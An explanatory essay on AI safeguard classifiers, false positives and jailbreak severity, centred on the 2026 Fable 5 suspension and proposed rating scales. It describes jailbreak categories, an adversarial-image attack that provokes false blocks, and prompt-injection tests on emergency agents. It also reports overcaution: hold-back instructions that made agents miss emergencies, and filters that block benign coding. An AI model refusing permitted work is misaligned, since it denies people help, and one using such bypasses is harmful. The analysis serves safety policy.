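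Anthropic therefore checks the applicant's security as well as its identity. Members must use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. For Defense Access, the digital keys that let software use the model must expire within seven days, so a thief can't use a stolen one for long. From 15 December 2026, that tier will no longer allow these keys. Organisations in the higher tiers must also run background checks and use devices they control. If they exceed the user limit, all their workspaces lose access until they are back under it.

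None of this helps if the verified organisation itself has harmful aims. The state-linked laboratories in Anthropic's threat report had real scientists and real addresses, and some might have passed an identity check. Monitoring is supposed to catch such cases, and the security programme requires data retention by default. But organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero retention. Anthropic relies more heavily on having vetted exempt members correctly.

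### When someone provokes a false positive

An attacker can also cause false positives deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made changes to harmless pictures, too small for people to see, so that image safety classifiers would reject them. An attacker could post such pictures online, and anyone who later used one in an ordinary request would have that request blocked. The technique worked 78% to 84% of the time on four classifiers.

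The researchers assumed the attacker had full access to the classifier, which is realistic for models anyone can download but not for the classifiers around Claude. They also tested images, so their success rates don't carry over to text.

The choice of response matters more when someone can provoke false positives on another person's requests. If the developer falls back to an older model, the victim gets a somewhat worse answer. If it refuses the request, a competitor could make a service look broken. If it closes accounts after repeated flags, someone could get another person banned, which is one more reason to have a human review the flags first.

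### When a refusal is dangerous

A mistaken refusal is an annoyance for most chatbot users, but it could kill someone in the setting that *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested. AI agents were given simulated tools for dispatching emergency crews and sending public alerts, then shown scenarios based on real emergency calls and disaster messages, some of which contained attacks. If missing an emergency is as bad as carrying out a harmful request, B equals H, and the developer should block only when harm is more likely than not.

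Telling the agents to hold back when in doubt did badly by that standard. With this instruction, two of the three models missed every emergency in the test, while the success rate of attacks changed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

Microsoft's Azure filter, which screened the prompts before GPT-5 received them, added to the problem. It stopped 11 to 15 of the attacks in each round, but counting its effects also raised the share of emergencies missed from 62.5% to 66.7% with no other defence, and from 37.5% to 44.4% with the researchers' own defence. Both increases are consistent with the filter blocking one emergency out of nine. Such a filter can therefore stop a real call for help, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would. GPT-5 itself was responsible for most of the missed emergencies.

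Yusuf and colleagues' own defence treated suspicious text as untrusted and sent an agent's riskier actions to a person when it detected signs of manipulation. On GPT-5, this reduced their combined measure of harm from 1.00 to 0.60, while the instruction to hold back raised it to 1.60. An emergency centre has staff on duty who can decide in time whether to allow those actions, but a public chatbot usually has no such staff.

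## How serious is it when a request gets past the classifier?

Someone who gets past a classifier may get working attack code, or an answer that the developer thought harmless and blocked only as a precaution. A wide safety margin makes harmless answers more common among evasions, so the number of evasions alone can be a misleading measure of harm.

Suppose testers try 100 tasks, of which 20 are harmful, 30 are harmless but look similar, and 50 are plainly harmless. A classifier with a narrow margin blocks only the 20 harmful tasks, and the testers get past it on two of them. A classifier with a wide margin also blocks the 30 lookalikes, and the testers get past it on one harmful task and nine lookalikes. Evasions rise from two to ten, and the share of blocked tasks that the testers unblock doubles from 10% to 20%, but they get help with one harmful task instead of two. The nine lookalikes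 count as evasions only because the wide margin blocks them, whereas with the narrow margin the model would have answered all 30.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it sorted jailbreaks by what they unblock:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin and sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the core harmful behaviours.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic typically considers these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them.
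- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

A narrow jailbreak can still be very serious if it unblocks what the attacker lacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when aimed at high-risk subjects.

The categories also don't reflect how capable the model is. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The US government did not restrict that model, but two months later it restricted Fable 5, a stronger one, over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow.

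Jailbreak counts are more useful when testers ask only for dangerous help and the differences are large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, describes running the same attacks on four frontier models to seek help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. A gap that size probably reflects a real difference in safeguards, even without a severity score for each jailbreak.

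### The Amazon report and the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Within days, Amazon's researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call he had scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

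On Friday, 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the administration had pleaded with the company for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat.

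The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days before losing access for nearly three weeks.

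### How dangerous was the bypass?

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On 30 June, the company added in a fuller account that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, all found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that nothing the bypass exposed required a model as strong as Mythos.

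That is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The bypass would have been much more serious if it had also worked on flaws that other models can't find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, doubted that it would work on them. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon had not claimed this was possible.

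The exploit code is also harder to classify than the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat exploit development as high-risk dual use, not as part of the margin. Anthropic could still call the jailbreak minor, because its definition allows for some ambiguous behaviour and so many other models could write the same code. But someone judging by the type of request would rate the incident as more serious than someone judging by what the answer added.

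The government seems to have judged the model more by what it could do without safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because the bypass suggested that people might reach the rest of Fable 5's abilities. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the concern that, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release publicly without safeguards, easily bypassed safeguards would leave a foreseeable risk to national security.

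Officials had some technical basis for their decision. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration then considered the evidence sufficient. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the source of the finding a highly credible partner of both sides and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But the government has given outsiders little to assess. According to S&P Global, a Commerce Department under secretary would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's reported role when a member of Congress later asked about it.

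Most of the security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. In an interview with The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her and that the report showed "the model working as intended". Her opinion is credible because she had read the evidence, though Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

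Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They challenged the government's reasoning more directly than Anthropic did, since Anthropic agreed that the unguarded model was exceptionally dangerous and disputed only how much of it the bypass had exposed.

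The experts make a strong case about the answers themselves. It remains unclear whether the technique could have gone further, and CNAS still described the severity as contested two weeks after the suspension.

### The new classifier and its price

The classifier that Anthropic trained with the government's help blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block variations on it.

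The downside is more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic hasn't quantified. Its rules list debugging as benign, so the classifiers aren't meant to stop these requests.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The company reports no rates or hours from these tests, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own account. The Center for AI Safety notes that, days before the suspension, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

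If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, researchers in the Commerce Department thought highly of the same safeguards that their department had found inadequate in June, which is awkward for the government. Because the praise covers both the original safeguards and the new ones, it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

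#### Does every bypass lead to a broader block?

A developer that answers each reported bypass with another block could gradually make its model much less useful. Suppose each new block wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless coding requests. A programmer who makes 200 requests a day would see one extra interruption every five days after the first block, and two a day after ten blocks.

A classifier with a wide margin blocks more harmless work, which gives people more chances to get past it without obtaining anything dangerous. If the developer treats each of these evasions as a failure to fix, it will widen the margin again and create more opportunities for minor jailbreaks.

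The incentives also favour blocking. In June a single reported bypass took the model offline, while false positives affected many users, each only slightly. CNAS observes that developers facing powerful attacks often have to overcorrect and catch benign requests. Anthropic warned in its statement that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. Stamos, worried about defenders, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

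False positives rose with the July classifier but fell with Fable 5.1 in September, partly because Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The new rule probably permits much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, although not the exploit demonstration. If so, Anthropic blocked more harmless programming over the summer to stop a kind of work that it decided to allow in September.

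The June block may still have been worthwhile for users, because it helped restore access to the rest of the model. It probably did little to prevent cyberattacks, since an attacker stopped by the classifier could have used Haiku 4.5 for the same demonstration.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute in June was hard to resolve partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

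The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is merely informational, and the four above it run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To rate a jailbreak, an assessor scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
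| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work or stays confidential | It is already public |

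The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the assessor can ignore the other axes. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

The assessor can use judgement to raise that level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique itself was narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer had no quick way to stop the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

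#### The same finding at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in logging software. The example assumes that a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, and that no other tool could have found it then. The capability gain is therefore above zero, so the assessor also scores the other axes. The assessor could then use judgement to raise the result further, because the flaw was new, critical and in software that a huge number of programs used.

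The company then imagines a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to do exactly the same thing and find Log4Shell. Every vulnerability scanner now detects that flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

The bypass in Amazon's report would score CJS-0 on the scale if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unblocked. An official who thought the technique exposed part of Mythos would score capability gain higher. Applying the scale can't resolve this disagreement, but it suggests a test that could, which is to try the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find.

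Because the comparison changes with time, a rating can go out of date. A developer that added a block in response to a serious jailbreak could rate the jailbreak again a year later. If the level had fallen, the developer could remove the block and end the false positives it caused. The drawback is that the scale measures only what one jailbreak adds. If a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0, even though attackers had become more dangerous.

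Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. A technique that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on every other axis totals 4, and so does one that scores 1 on each axis. The assessor can correct this by raising a rating, but whether to do so is left to their discretion.

### Who should do the grading?

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic would be grading failures of its own product. If it gives a low rating, it can avoid retraining a classifier, annoying customers or withdrawing a model. The floor offers limited protection, because a company that wanted a low level could give low scores on the axes. In June, Anthropic picked the models for the comparison, chose an outside expert to read the report and decided that the jailbreak was minor. Its conclusion may well be right, but another assessor should be able to repeat the work. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns,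 Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted to very limited knowledge of the details. It also criticised the company for trying to write rules for the whole industry.

CNAS proposed in June that CAISI and the NSA should do the assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it and its variations on models across the industry, and match the response to the risk, from fixing one technique to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. CNAS's four proposed axes overlap with Anthropic's but include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent. Depth would distinguish the single answers that the UK AI Security Institute obtained from Fable 5 within hours from the long cyberattack tasks that its testers couldn't reliably complete before release.

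Testing variations on other companies' models would fill the main gap in Anthropic's evidence. But the government isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic either. Earlier in 2026, it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the June order, according to CyberScoop. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic says it supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process.

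By November 2026 an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had taken up the idea. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped to write the framework. Its four components match those in the draft, and each is scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A score of 3 for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.

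Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This could fix some of the problems with simply adding the scores, since a trivial jailbreak couldn't get a high rating just for being public and easy to use. The developer should still handle a finding that scores zero, but through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

At the start of December, the industry still had no settled standard. The Forum was taking comments on its revised draft framework until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A common scale would make their ratings easier to compare, but developers would still be writing the rules for judging their own safeguards.
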